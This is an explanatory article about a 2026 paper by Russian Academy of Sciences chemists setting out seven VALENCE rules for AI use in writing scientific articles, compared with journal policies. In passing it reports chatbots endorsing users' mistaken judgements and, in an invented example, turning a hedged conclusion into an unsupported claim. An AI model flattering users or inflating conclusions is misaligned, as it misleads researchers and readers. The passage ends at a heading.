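# The October 2026 paper by members of the Russian Academy of Sciences on using AI to prepare scientific articles

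## The paper, its authors and its journal

"Искусственный интеллект в подготовке научных статей" ("Artificial Intelligence in the Preparation of Scientific Articles") appeared in the autumn of 2026 in *Uspekhi Khimii*, a review journal whose English edition is *Russian Chemical Reviews*. Its 24 authors are all members of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and all are chemists or materials scientists. They accept AI as a tool for translating, editing and structuring a text, but leave scientific conclusions, the checking of facts and references, and responsibility for the publication to people. They set out their conditions in seven rules under the acronym VALENCE, which is also the chemical term for an atom's capacity to form bonds.

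The journal's number for the paper is RCR5247. On 2 October Vedeneeva (2026) reported in the newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets, in *О том, что многие делают, но боятся признаться* ("What many do but are afraid to admit"), that the paper had appeared "the other day". The press service of the Ministry of Science and Higher Education also publicised it, and on 4 October the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, relayed the announcement in *Семь принципов проверки* (2026) ("Seven principles of checking"). The broadcaster RT followed on 6 October, and three weeks later the business daily Kommersant printed a long interview with one of the authors. Everything said here about the paper's contents is based on these press reports and on what two of the authors told interviewers.

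According to Vedeneeva's headline, scientists have "approved" the use of AI in preparing articles; according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's, chemists have proposed to "regulate" it. Both descriptions are fair, since the paper will read as permission to someone who assumed that journals forbid AI translation and as a restriction to someone who has been pasting in chatbot output unread. When summing up the paper's message, Vedeneeva put an exclamation mark in brackets after the word for "may", then added that the scientist alone is responsible for the result.

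The Russian verb in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's headline, *reglamentirovat'*, means to lay down a procedure rather than to legislate. Larina's (2026) RT article, *«Проверить суть идей и их ценность»* ("Checking the substance of ideas and their value"), blurred this distinction a little by placing the chemists' rules among interviews about regulating AI in general. Alexander Kugaevskikh of ITMO University told Larina that regulation is needed above all where mistakes have serious consequences, from threats to people's lives to large financial losses. He was arguing about what the state should do, whereas the chemists were addressing colleagues who write articles. None of the reports mentions a proposed law or penalty.

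### Who signed it

In Kommersant's interview *Компас в руках исследователя* (2026) ("A compass in the researcher's hands"), Yulia Gorbunova, a co-author and the rector of Skoltech, a technology university in Moscow, said that 20 of the 24 co-authors are academicians and four are corresponding members, all from the Academy's division of chemistry and materials sciences. Academicians are the Academy's full members, and corresponding members rank below them.

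The press named eight of the paper's authors. Sergei Aldoshin and Stepan Kalmykov are vice-presidents of the Academy. The other six are academicians: Gorbunova, Valentin Ananikov, Mikhail Egorov, Vladimir Ivanov, Aslan Tsivadze and Irina Beletskaya. According to Vedeneeva, the authors represent some of the country's strongest research organisations, including the Zelinsky Institute of Organic Chemistry, the Kurnakov Institute of General and Inorganic Chemistry, Skoltech and Moscow State University.

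Several of these people also hold editorial posts at chemistry journals. Egorov is editor-in-chief of Russian Chemical Reviews, which published the paper. In August 2025, the journal's *Editorial Team* page listed Ananikov, who runs a laboratory at the Zelinsky Institute, as deputy editor-in-chief and Aldoshin as a board member. Ananikov's entry was the only one to include "Application of AI in chemical research" among the specialities. He is also editor-in-chief of a second journal (ISSN 2686-9535), and Egorov sits on its board. Tsivadze edits the Russian Journal of Physical Chemistry A.

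Editors who sign a set of rules can adopt them in their own journals without asking anyone else, so the paper has a more direct route into practice than most statements of principle. But the journal's editor-in-chief, deputy editor and a board member published the paper there themselves, so its publication is weak evidence that the rules would satisfy referees who had no part in writing them.

### The journal

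The Academy founded *Uspekhi Khimii* ("Advances in Chemistry") in 1932. The English edition dates back to 1960, according to the journal's history page. It was online with Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry from 1992 to 2008, then with the Institute of Physics in London, and has been on the journal's own site since June 2022. The Zelinsky Institute, where Egorov and Ananikov work, has been the publisher and a co-founder since 2004.

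Uspekhi Khimii is a monthly journal that publishes reviews, which are articles that survey and assess existing research. By its own description, it has the highest impact factor of any Russian scientific journal. Its impact factor was 7.7 for 2022, meaning that articles from the two preceding years were cited an average of 7.7 times each that year, and 7.0 for 2023. A paper about writing papers is unusual among reviews of catalysis and polymer chemistry, but the choice of journal makes some sense. A chemistry review can cite several hundred works, and its value depends on those citations being real and on the cited works containing what the reviewer attributes to them. Citations are also one of the places where a careless user of AI is most likely to make mistakes, as discussed below.

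### Whether the Academy has taken a position

The Russian Academy of Sciences is a learned society whose members elect new members. It also gives the government expert opinions on science policy and publicly funded research. It ran a large network of research institutes until a 2013 reform removed them from its control. The Science Ministry now oversees the institutes, although many still carry the Academy's name. The Academy's vice-presidents are deputies to its president, Gennady Krasnikov, and each oversees part of its work.

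An Academy position would normally come from its general meeting or its presidium, the smaller body that governs between meetings. Vedeneeva, Rossiyskaya Gazeta and Kommersant mention no decision by either, nor one by the chemistry division. According to Gorbunova in Kommersant, chemists got together and tried to formulate rules because they thought it was time to discuss the subject. So the paper represents the views of its 24 authors. The signatures of two vice-presidents lend it authority, and the Academy is a founder of the journal, but neither fact makes it Academy policy. A notice from the ministry's press service does not make it a ministry order either. A chemist who submits to a journal that has not adopted VALENCE has to follow that journal's rules and may ignore VALENCE.

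Krasnikov had spoken about AI in August, some weeks before the paper came out. Verpeta (2026), in *Академик РАН рассказал о возможностях ИИ в научных исследованиях* ("Academician describes the possibilities of AI in research"), quoted the president on large facilities such as SKIF, a new synchrotron light source in Siberia, and on how machine learning could use the databases they produce. He was discussing AI as a tool for making discoveries, whereas the 24 chemists were writing about the stage at which a scientist turns findings into an article.

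Kommersant introduced the chemists as the first in Russian science to agree on rules for working with AI. They may well be the first group of Academy members to do so, but people in Russian publishing had been working on the question for at least two years. In May 2024 Zeldina (2024) presented *Политика журнала в отношении искусственного интеллекта* ("A journal's policy on artificial intelligence") at a conference in Kaliningrad, covering the questions that such a policy has to answer. The discussion was not limited to Russia. In *The 2025 Landscape of Generative AI in Scholarly Writing and Publishing*, Raitskaya and Tikhonova (2025) found that scholars were moving from describing the problem to setting norms, as the chemists' paper does. Those scholars emphasised transparency, accountability and continued human oversight.

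### How a language model writes, and why it gets things wrong

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code on request. The kind most relevant to writing articles is the large language model, which developers train on very large amounts of text and which underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes all the tokens of the text so far and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software then picks one, usually a likely one and often with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the whole computation again. In symbols, the probability of a text made up of the tokens w₁ to wₙ is

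P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". A page of prose is the outcome of perhaps a thousand such steps.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over existing text, have it predict each next token, and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. They then train the model further, on examples of good answers and on scores for its own attempts, so that it follows instructions.

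In that first and largest stage of training, the model learns to match the text it is given, so it can write a sentence that reads like ordinary scientific prose but is false. For example, the melting point of benzoic acid, about 122 °C, appears in many handbooks and articles, so a model will almost always get it right. If a compound was made only once and described in a single 1987 paper, the model can still complete the sentence "the compound melts at" with a number of plausible size in the correct units. The reader can't tell from the wording which of the two figures to trust. Later training can teach a model to admit ignorance, and sometimes does, but it also teaches the model to guess if the scoring gives credit for a right answer and none for "I don't know".

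References are a particularly bad case because their form is so regular. Surnames, a year, a journal, a volume and a page number always come in much the same order, and a model can fill each slot with something plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that it gets each of the five right 95 per cent of the time, and that the errors are independent. The whole reference would then be correct with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. In a list of 40 references, around nine would contain a mistake. Some would only have a wrong page number. Others would be invented references, which cite a work that does not exist or does not contain what the author claims.

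Chatbots that search the web or a database before answering do much better on the first half of that definition, since a reference copied from a database at least exists. They help less with the second half, because a real paper on the right subject can still fail to support the sentence that cites it, and only someone who reads the paper will notice. Larina, writing in October 2026, lists such faults among the problems that remain despite rapid progress. She adds a less familiar problem, that a chatbot may support a user's mistaken judgement. For an author this could be worse than a false page number. A chemist who asks whether the data support a favourite mechanism, and is told eloquently that they do, becomes more confident without gaining any evidence.

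These errors matter more because they are hard to recognize. Zeldina told the Kaliningrad audience that chatbots answer questions in any language, in a style sometimes indistinguishable from a person's, and that a user can produce scientific-looking text with one in very little time and with little effort. Editors could once treat clumsy prose as a rough warning of careless work. This was never a good test, because plenty of careful chemists write poor English, and chatbots have made it almost useless.

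### From draft to published article

Publishing a scientific article usually involves searching the literature, processing the data, outlining and drafting the text, translating and editing it, compiling the references and formatting the manuscript for the journal. Authors then submit it, correspond with the editor and referees, and revise it. They can use a language model at any of these stages, and some do so at nearly all of them. *Practical Experience in the Application of Artificial Intelligence in Taxonomic Research* (Omelko, 2026) describes the use of AI in taxonomy, the classification of living things, for searching the literature, extracting data from catalogues and old publications, drafting species descriptions, compiling reference lists, processing images, editing language and corresponding with editors and reviewers. Omelko found that AI can speed up routine tasks considerably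 and sometimes improves the presentation, but insists that the researcher must verify its output.

The checking is much easier at some stages than at others. Formatting is close to harmless, because a wrong margin doesn't change any scientific claim. Kalmykov said in RIA Novosti's December 2026 article *Вице-президент РАН признался, что делегирует ИИ оформление отчетов* ("Academy vice-president admits delegating the formatting of reports to AI") that he uses AI to format his own reports to GOST, the Russian state standards.

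Translation carries more risk, and it is perhaps the most attractive use for Russian authors, since many of them work in Russian and publish in English. The author can compare the translation with the original and usually knows what each sentence was meant to convey. But a smooth translation can turn "may indicate" into "indicates", and a tired author is likely to miss the change. A literature search or first draft has no original to compare with, because the model supplies the content as well as the wording. To check it, the author has to go back to the sources and the data, which may take as long as writing the passage.

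Apart from inaccuracy, loss of confidentiality is a risk at every stage. An author or referee who pastes an unpublished manuscript into a commercial chatbot sends it to a company's servers, and in the referee's case the manuscript belongs to someone else.

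## The seven rules and how an author would apply them

The chemists allow authors to use AI to translate, edit and structure a text and for "other auxiliary tasks", but leave conclusions, checking and responsibility to people. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports this division but doesn't explain which other tasks count as auxiliary, so an author has to infer them from the examples.

The author already has the content in the three named tasks, but drawing conclusions and checking facts determine whether that content is true. By this logic, shortening an abstract is an auxiliary task, but explaining an unexpected peak in a spectrum is not.

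Valentin Ananikov was somewhat more permissive when he talked to Vedeneeva. The uses he wants authors to disclose include "creating" and "analysing" text, and in his example a chatbot did the initial organisation of a literature review. He ruled out using AI to create an appearance of new knowledge, to generate results that don't exist, or to replace the author's scientific judgement. A chatbot's first draft of an introduction would break none of these prohibitions if the author checked and took responsibility for it. It is less clear whether the chemists would call it an auxiliary task.

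Taken literally, the division would also stop an author from asking a chatbot to check a table for arithmetic errors, even though software often finds mistakes that tired people miss. A more sensible reading is that authors may use any tool to look for errors but can't count a clean result as their own check.

### The rules one by one

Rossiyskaya Gazeta lists the seven rules in a single sentence. In English they come to this:

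1. Verify facts and references.
2. State substantial use of AI openly.
3. Limit the model's role to permitted tasks.
4. Edit the output thoroughly.
5. Do not name AI as a co-author.
6. Cite sources correctly, and protect rights and confidentiality.
7. Make sure that the work meets scientific and journal standards.

The paper's own wording may differ, and the newspaper doesn't give the word behind each letter of VALENCE.

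The duty to verify facts and references guards against plausible falsehoods, including invented references. To check a reference, the author first finds the work, usually through its DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article), and compares the names, year and pages. The author then reads the relevant passage and decides whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Skipping this second step is risky because a real work can still be irrelevant. The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* reports that when chemistry students checked references that AI had generated for their essays, only 58 per cent of those they confirmed as real were relevant to the topic.

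If a review cites 300 works and each check takes ten minutes, the author needs 50 hours, which is more than a working week. The rule also applies when the author doesn't use AI, at least as Rossiyskaya Gazeta words it. For example, a chemist who copies 30 references from someone else's review without opening them breaks it.

The rule on openness is meant to help readers and editors, who can check a translated passage more carefully if they know that software translated it. Ananikov also presented it as a help to authors. Colleagues had told him that they felt uncomfortable because they used AI and didn't know how to describe this properly, and that they feared rejection or the disapproval of other scientists. A standard form of words solves the first problem but not the second, because a referee may still think less of an article when its author discloses the use of AI, and the author can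 avoid that risk by keeping quiet. Ananikov's answer is that AI is a normal working tool that nobody needs to hide. In practice, this will be true only if referees agree with him, and the journal editors among the 24 authors are better placed than most people to persuade them.

Limiting the model to permitted tasks helps prevent an author from gradually handing it scientific work. For example, an author might ask a chatbot to improve the English of a paragraph, then to make the argument clearer, then to add a sentence on why the yield fell. The chatbot will usually do all three, so the author has to notice when the requests move from language to chemistry. The easiest way to comply is to list the permitted tasks before starting.

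The chemists sort uses of AI by task, not quantity. Their rules allow an author to use a chatbot to translate a 40-page review but not to settle a one-sentence conclusion. The journal editors whose panel discussion appears in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) judged acceptable use mainly by whether the authors could take responsibility for the work, rather than by the amount of generated text or code alone. In most cases the two approaches lead to the same answer. They can differ when an author takes an idea from a chatbot, understands it fully and is ready to defend it. That author has taken responsibility but may have gone beyond the permitted tasks.

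Thorough editing fixes faults that a fact-check can miss. A paragraph can be factually correct but still be vague, repeat itself, use two names for one compound or emphasize a minor result. "Thoroughly" is hard to measure, though. Counting changed words would be a poor method, because a good translation may need few changes, and an author whose English is weaker than the chatbot's could easily make it worse. A better test is whether the author has compared every sentence with the original and would have been willing to write it.

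Ananikov said that AI systems should not be listed as co-authors. People tried to list them, especially in the first years of generative models, and he said editors are still asked whether they should be. His moral reason is that an author is someone who has consciously contributed to the work, whereas an AI system carries out commands. His legal reason is that an author has to accept responsibility, fulfil the publication agreement and sign a contract with the journal, which software has no legal standing to do.

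The legal reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on how much the software contributes. Two of the editors on the panel, Wang and Xie, acknowledged that generative AI may eventually supply a major share of an intellectual product, which would make it less convincing to say that "it only carries out commands". Wang distinguished intellectual contribution from the ability to approve a submission and answer for it. On that view, a system could produce most of an article's intellectual content and still not qualify as an author. Readers would then learn about its role only from the disclosure statement, so the ban on AI co-authors makes honest disclosure more important.

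The rule on citing, rights and confidentiality combines duties that come up at different times. To cite correctly, an author has to check that the references are real and ask where each substantial idea in the generated text came from. A model can reproduce another scientist's idea or phrasing without naming the source, and an author who publishes it has committed plagiarism, perhaps unknowingly. Protecting rights includes not uploading a co-author's unpublished data without permission.

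Confidentiality is the sixth rule, but an author has to apply it first. A bad translation can be corrected later, but a text can't be recalled from a company's server. Before pasting anything, the author needs to read the provider's terms, find out whether the company stores the text or trains models on it, and decide what to leave out. A laboratory with sensitive results can download an open model and run it on its own computers.

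The final rule, on scientific and journal standards, makes clear that following VALENCE is not enough by itself. Ananikov began his summary of the rules with the duty to follow the target journal's disclosure requirements. Following the rules also does not make the science good, and, as *Generative AI in Publishing* notes too, an editor may still reject an article with an exemplary AI statement because the work is weak.

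### What the author has to declare

The chemists propose that authors state that they used AI, what they used it for, and that people checked, edited and approved the whole text. Ananikov gave Vedeneeva a sample sentence that names the DeepSeek model, with a space for its version or date. It lists the tasks as the initial organisation of the literature review, stylistic editing and translation, and mentions that the author checked the result afterwards. He added that authors should name the section concerned where necessary.

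The sample identifies the tool, which the three-part formula as reported doesn't require. Giving the version is useful because companies often change a chatbot without changing its name, so somebody investigating an error a year later may find that the same product behaves quite differently. But the sample mentions only a check, while the formula also covers human editing and approval of the text. An author can easily include everything from both.

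The statement of purpose is the easiest part to write badly. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) gives the example "AI was used for manuscript preparation", which doesn't distinguish correcting the language from framing the concepts. That sentence arguably meets the first two of the chemists' requirements because it mentions a purpose, but an editor would learn almost nothing from it.

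*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), an article on AI-supported scholarship, has a much better statement. Its author used generative models for language editing, translation support, feedback on structure and help with critical revision, which included finding counterarguments and implicit assumptions. The author then verified the factual claims and citations, revised the final wording and took full responsibility. The statement covers all three of the chemists' points in detail, although it doesn't name the models. One of the uses it describes, finding counterarguments, is difficult to place under VALENCE because it affects the substance of an article far more than translation does. Ananikov would probably accept it, since his test is who makes the decision and the author still decides which objections are good.

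Better wording can only partly fix a weakness in the third part of the formula. An editor can't tell from "People checked the whole text" which people did the checking. In an article with 24 authors, it could have been one doctoral student. Naming the person who checked the text would add only a few words and give that person a good reason to do it properly.

### A worked example

In this invented example, Orlova, a chemist at a Russian institute, has finished a draft in Russian of an article she wants to submit to an English-language journal. It describes a palladium-on-carbon catalyst that speeds up the Suzuki coupling, a reaction that joins two carbon-based fragments. She can filter off the catalyst afterwards and reuse it.

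She starts with the journal's instructions, which call for an AI statement at the end of the article. She reads the chatbot provider's terms and finds that the company stores what users enter. Her institute hopes to patent her method of preparing the catalyst, so she decides to translate the paragraph describing it herself and keep it out of the chatbot. Her two co-authors agree that she can upload the rest. She lists three tasks for the chatbot: to translate, to edit the English and to suggest a better order for the introduction.

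She pastes in the experimental section and tells the chatbot to leave all numbers and formulas as they are. The translation reads well, but when she compares it with the original line by line, she finds that her instruction caused an error. The chatbot kept the comma as she had asked, so "1,250 г" became "1,250 g". Russian uses a comma as the decimal mark, so she had weighed out 1.25 grams, but an English reader would see more than a kilogram.

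A few lines later, "5 масс. %" (5 per cent by mass) has become "5 mol %", a proportion by number of atoms. Palladium atoms are much heavier than carbon atoms, so in this material 5 per cent by mass is only about 0.6 per cent by number. A chemist who followed the English text would make a catalyst with roughly eight times as much palladium. Someone who read only the English would not notice either error, because the surrounding sentences read well.

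The chatbot suggests opening the introduction with the problem of catalysts that wear out, and Orlova prefers this to her own order. It also adds, as a linking sentence, that such catalysts usually lose half their activity within three runs, and supplies a reference. The DOI leads to a real article, but about a different reaction. She deletes both the sentence and the reference. To make the claim, she would have to find and read a source herself.

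Orlova has the most trouble with the closing paragraph. She wrote in Russian that the yield fell from 94 to 87 per cent over five runs, that analysis found no palladium in the filtered solution, and that this is consistent with the reaction taking place on the solid. She asks the chatbot to shorten this, and it returns, "The catalyst is stable and operates by a fully heterogeneous mechanism", meaning that everything happens on the surface of the solid. That is a new conclusion, and her data don't support it. Palladium can dissolve during the reaction and settle back on the carbon as the mixture cools, so a clean solution at the end doesn't prove that none dissolved. She restores her own claim in plainer English.

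She then adds the paragraph that she translated herself, compares every number with her laboratory notebook and opens every reference, including those she chose before using the chatbot. Her co-authors read the whole article, make some changes and approve it. The statement at the end reads:

> We used DeepSeek (version and date of use) to translate this article from Russian, except for the part on preparing the catalyst, to edit the English, and to suggest the order of the Introduction. We took no data, references or conclusions from it. M. Orlova compared the translation with the original and checked all numbers and references. All three authors edited the whole text and approved the final version.

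The second sentence goes beyond what the chemists ask for. Orlova includes it because "edit the English" would also describe what happened to her closing paragraph before she corrected it. She still has to do all the checking, but the chatbot saves her most of the translating, which makes it worthwhile for someone who writes English slowly.

### When use is substantial, and when editing becomes drafting

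Authors have to disclose only "substantial" use, and neither Rossiyskaya Gazeta's summary nor Ananikov's gives a threshold. Yulia Gorbunova told Kommersant that nobody is surprised when Word corrects mistakes automatically, and that most people already use built-in translators, so it is pointless to pretend otherwise. This is a good argument for permitting AI, but nobody discloses the use of Word, so an author could reasonably ask why using a chatbot requires a statement if it is the same kind of tool.

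A chatbot can change a claim in the middle of a fluent paragraph, which is usually harder to notice than a spelling corrector changing a word. One possible test of substantial use is therefore whether an undetected mistake by the tool could alter something that readers rely on. Translating an article would count as substantial, but correcting commas would not. Having a chatbot format a reference list would also count, because a wrong digit can send the reader to the wrong article. A threshold based on the percentage of the text would be easier to apply, but it would miss Orlova's closing paragraph, which was a tiny part of her article. In doubtful cases the author loses little by disclosing, unless the journal's referees hold it against them.

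The boundary between editing and drafting a conclusion is similarly blurred. Suppose an author gives a chatbot the sentence about the yield falling from 94 to 87 per cent. "Correct the grammar" is a request for editing, and "What does this show about the mechanism?" is a request for a conclusion. "Make this stronger" sounds like a request for editing, but it often leads the chatbot to change the conclusion, because the quickest way to strengthen a scientific sentence is to remove its qualifications.

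Ananikov says that if a chatbot's output touches on the interpretation of data or on conclusions, the researcher must make the decision and do the checking. So an author may read a chatbot's proposed interpretation and even adopt it after testing it. This is more realistic than a ban, which nobody could monitor. But reading a persuasive explanation makes it harder to decide freely, because the author may stop looking for others. A careful author can write the conclusions before opening the chatbot and keep the dated file, which also provides some evidence of which ideas were the author's own.

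### Reviewers, images, data and code

The paper's title limits it to the preparation of scientific articles, and the rules as reported address authors. A referee who puts a confidential manuscript into a chatbot would violate the spirit of the confidentiality rule, but isn't preparing an article. Other rules explicitly cover referees. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, includes reviewers and editors in *V. Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, and so do the journals of Kemerovo State University in their *Политика использования искусственного интеллекта* (2026) ("Policy on the use of artificial intelligence"). Several of the 24 chemists are editors who send manuscripts to referees, so they could easily have extended the rules to referees.

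In chemistry, a picture is often the evidence itself. Ananikov's prohibition on results that don't exist would cover an invented electron micrograph, a picture of a material's fine structure. It is less clear how he would judge a real micrograph sharpened by AI. If the software redraws the particles' edges, it can change their apparent size, which may be what the author is reporting. Hswen, another of the editors on the panel, opposed both generated and enhanced images of human specimens, cells, tissues and organisms because such changes may misrepresent the evidence, an argument that applies equally to images of catalysts.

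Rossiyskaya Gazeta's summary doesn't mention data or computer code. Many chemists who had a chatbot write a short program to calculate reaction rates would call this an auxiliary task. But an error in the program could change every rate in the article, even if the text had no mistakes. Under the duty to check facts, the author would have to test the program, for example on data for which the correct answer is known. It is uncertain whether the author should also disclose this use of AI under VALENCE, since Ananikov's list of uses concerns text.

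### Who would enforce the rules

The proposal includes no penalty, so enforcement would fall to the journals that adopt the rules. The ICMJE takes a firmer approach. Its 2026 recommendations treat failure to disclose AI use as possible scientific misconduct, according to *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025).

Many Russian journals would be starting without a policy on generative AI. Zeldina (2025) said in a June 2025 talk, *Разработка политики научного журнала в отношении генИИ* ("Developing a journal's policy on generative AI"), that most journals hadn't stated a position and that far from all authors were ready to admit using it. A short ready-made list could be useful to those journals. Kemerovo State University already has a policy, which has been in force since 15 January 2026.

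Even a willing editor can check only some of the rules. An AI system in the list of authors is obvious at a glance. References take more work, but sampling helps. Suppose that 15 of a review's 300 references are invented and an editor looks up 20 at random. The probability of finding at least one is

1 − (285/300 × 284/299 × … × 266/281) ≈ 0.65,

or roughly two chances in three. One invented reference would be reason enough to send the manuscript back and ask the author to check the rest. An editor has no comparable way to find out whether the author edited the output thoroughly, kept the chatbot to permitted tasks or protected a colleague's data. Xie argued on the panel that journals can neither prevent the use of generative AI nor reliably police it. He would have them judge the scholarship on its merits, provided that the authors are open about their use and the intellectual work is their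 own. But openness is itself one of the things that a journal can't reliably police.

The 24 chemists' own article might contain a model disclosure statement, but Rossiyskaya Gazeta doesn't report whether it includes one or whether they used AI to write it. Stepan Kalmykov's remark to RIA Novosti about having AI format his work was about reports. The rules don't require a statement from authors who used no AI or used it only trivially, so when an article has none, the author may have used no AI, considered the use too minor to mention, or hidden it. A journal could remove much of this ambiguity by requiring a statement from every author, including those who used no AI.

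## How the rules compare with those journals already have

Authors have to follow the rules of the journal they submit to, so VALENCE makes a difference only where it is stricter than the journal's rules or where the journal has no rules on AI. Many journals take their AI rules from two bodies, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) and the ICMJE. COPE, which advises journals and publishers on research integrity, issued a short position statement on AI tools and authorship in February 2023. The ICMJE has a longer section on AI that covers authors, reviewers and editors.

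Chemists also have to consider the rules of the American Chemical Society (ACS), which publishes many of the leading journals in their field. *American Chemical Society AI Guidelines* (2026), from the manuscript-editing company Enago, goes through the society's policy task by task. The large commercial publisher in the table is Wiley. Paul Albert, who co-edits its journal *Statistics in Medicine*, explained Wiley's rules to the other editors on the panel in *Generative AI in Publishing*.

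| Rules | Permitted tasks | What to disclose, and where | AI as author | Confidentiality | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALENCE | Translating, editing, structuring and "other auxiliary tasks" | Substantial use, its purpose, and that people checked, edited and approved the whole text; the journal decides where | No | Authors must protect it | No rule reported |
| ICMJE | No list | Which tool and for what purpose, at any stage; no fixed place | No | No uploading of submitted manuscripts to systems that can't assure confidentiality, unless the authors agree | Same ban on uploading; must disclose their own use of AI |
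| COPE statement | No list | Which tool and how, for writing, images and data work; in Methods or a similar section | No | No rule | No rule |
| ACS, according to Enago | Most tasks, but an editor may find the use too extensive | All use; text and images in the Acknowledgments, larger uses in Methods, graphics also in the caption | Outside the guide | Outside the guide | Outside the guide |
| Wiley, according to *Generative AI in Publishing* | Includes editing, developing and translating text | Substantial editing, development or translation, but not basic spelling and grammar | No | Reviewers may not give a manuscript to an AI system | May polish or organise their own thoughts with AI, but not generate a report |

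The ACS row has gaps because Enago sorts the policy by task. The society covers authorship and refereeing in its ethical guidelines, which it recently revised, according to ACS Publications' *ACS refreshes its guidelines to the ethical publication of chemical research*.

### What VALENCE shares with them and what it adds

Most of VALENCE was already standard. In February, Zeldina (2026), in *ГенИИ в работе редакции научного журнала* ("Generative AI in the work of a journal's editorial office"), summarized the common ground in four principles: an AI system can't be an author, a person must critically assess its output, authors must disclose its use, and only people bear responsibility. The chemists' rules contain all four, but require disclosure only for substantial use.

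The proposed disclosure statement resembles a sample from the publisher Elsevier that Zeldina had shown Russian editors in June 2025. In Elsevier's sample, the authors name the tool and their reason for using it, confirm that they reviewed and edited the content as needed, and take full responsibility for the publication. The chemists' version leaves out the tool's name but otherwise has nearly the same parts. It is a little stricter about checking, which has to cover the whole text.

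The rules differ on which uses of AI an author must disclose. An author who has a chatbot correct the commas would have to tell an ACS journal but not a Wiley one. VALENCE is closer to Wiley, but Wiley's wording is more useful because it requires disclosure for translation and exempts basic spelling and grammar correction. A journal that adopted the chemists' rules could use Wiley's distinction.

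VALENCE goes slightly further than the international documents in three places. The ICMJE makes people responsible for reviewing AI output and ensuring that it is accurate, while VALENCE specifically names facts and references as things to check. That is slightly better, because an author can accept responsibility for references without checking them.

The chemists also limit the model to a list of tasks, which the ICMJE and COPE do not. At ACS journals, an editor may decide after submission that the authors used AI too extensively, for example to generate substantive commentary or a long literature review, and reject the article or ask for changes. Authors would rather know the limit in advance, as they do under VALENCE, but VALENCE may allow extensive use that an ACS editor would question. In Ananikov's sample statement, a chatbot did the initial organisation of a literature review. An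 ACS editor who saw that statement on a 40-page review might well ask how much of the review the chatbot had written. The chemists clearly permit translation, which helps authors who write in Russian, whereas Enago found nothing specific about it in the ACS policy.

VALENCE's remaining addition is a requirement that authors protect confidentiality, which matters when the data belong partly to a co-author or an industrial partner. The ICMJE's confidentiality rule protects authors from editors and reviewers who might upload their manuscripts to AI tools.

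VALENCE has larger omissions, such as rules for reviewers and images. JAMA, the American medical journal, is at the other extreme and asks authors to report the tool, version, developer, date, purpose and affected content. According to Yulin Hswen, one of its editors, it bans AI for clinical images and for drafting opinion articles, letters and replies to reviewers, and discourages its use for references. A chemistry journal hardly needs all of this. But the ICMJE asks journals to have an AI policy that follows its principles, which cover reviewers and editors, so a journal that adopted VALENCE unchanged would still need to write its own rules for them.

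### Russian journals

Zeldina works for NEICON, an association that supports more than 800 journals in Russia and neighbouring countries. In mid-2025 she wrote on a slide that most journals had stated no position on generative AI, but she gave no count there. She deals with many editors, so her impression is an informed one, though it may well have become less true since.

In the same talk, Zeldina described how far policies differ. A strict journal allows generative AI only for spelling, punctuation and managing references. A more relaxed one also accepts help with readability and formatting, and a permissive one accepts help with ideas, study design, data analysis and code, provided that authors disclose all of it. VALENCE is closest to the middle of this range. Zeldina advised editors to adopt an existing policy rather than have none, and mentioned that the citation database Scopus recommends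 starting from Elsevier's. That policy is a strong competitor to the chemists' list because it also covers AI used in the research itself, which authors must report in the Methods section.

Russian editors had already accepted the principle behind VALENCE. Participants in the NIMU-2024 publishing conference resolved that the use of AI in publishing was irreversible, that a person must make every decision in a scientific study, and that journals should write the norms into their ethics documents.

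Kemerovo State University adopted an AI policy for its journals in January 2026. The policy is much longer than VALENCE and covers several points that the chemists leave open. Authors don't have to disclose an ordinary spelling checker such as Word's, as long as it doesn't use generative AI. For anything more, they must name the tool, its version and the specific purpose, and where possible provide any prompts that substantially influenced the content. The university also asks them to keep logs of their exchanges with the tool. An author who breaks the rules may face a correction, a retraction, a ban on new submissions or a letter to their employer.

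The policy is long but inconsistent. It allows AI to improve style but not to generate the main text, yet its list of uses to disclose includes generating parts of the introduction, discussion and conclusions. It also forbids authors to publish conclusions formed entirely by AI. An author could reasonably infer that a chatbot may write half of the conclusions if the author discloses it. The chemists' simpler rule, which leaves conclusions to people, is better here.

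The *Generative ai use policy* of the Russian journal Fundamental research is stricter. It permits machine translation, language editing, suggested outlines and code templates, all of which authors must check. Authors may not use AI to generate data or text or to fill gaps in tables, and they may not present AI-generated conclusions. They must check every reference manually against the original source and may not cite works they haven't read. They must disclose the use of AI in both the cover letter and the Methods section, and state whether the service was public, corporate or local.

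That last detail matters because the journal forbids authors to upload manuscripts to public AI services. It defines these as external platforms whose providers can store or use what people enter. Orlova, the chemist in the earlier example, would have broken this rule. She kept one sensitive paragraph out of the chatbot but entered the rest, which the provider stored. The journal permits machine translation, but most people do it with public services. To translate an article for Fundamental Research, she would need a model on her own computer or a corporate service that keeps the text private.

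Both publishers tightly restrict reviewers' use of AI. Kemerovo lets reviewers use it to improve the wording of a review if the criticism is their own, but they need the editors' permission before entering any part of the manuscript into a public or cloud service. Fundamental Research forbids them to upload even parts of their own review. These rules are in line with those Zeldina found elsewhere. Most policies ban reviewers from using AI because it may breach confidentiality, distort information or make it easier to manipulate reviewing, while a minority let reviewers edit their own comments with it.

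In *Бывает ли много интеллекта* ("Can there be too much intelligence?"), a Russian journal, The Journal of Soils and Environment, urges authors to abstain, at least temporarily, from using AI to write articles. The abstract gives no reasons. Zeldina favours regulated use, but her talks include two points an editor could use to support the appeal. Checking a chatbot's output often takes considerable time, and less experienced authors are more likely to miss its errors. The second point is a fairly good reason to ask doctoral students to abstain, but a poor reason to ask the same of a senior soil scientist who wants a finished text translated.

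This kind of appeal at least avoids having to define substantial use. It mainly disadvantages authors who write poor English and can't afford a translator. It also gives no guidance to those who use AI anyway, and gives them a new reason not to disclose it.

### Whether any journal has adopted VALENCE

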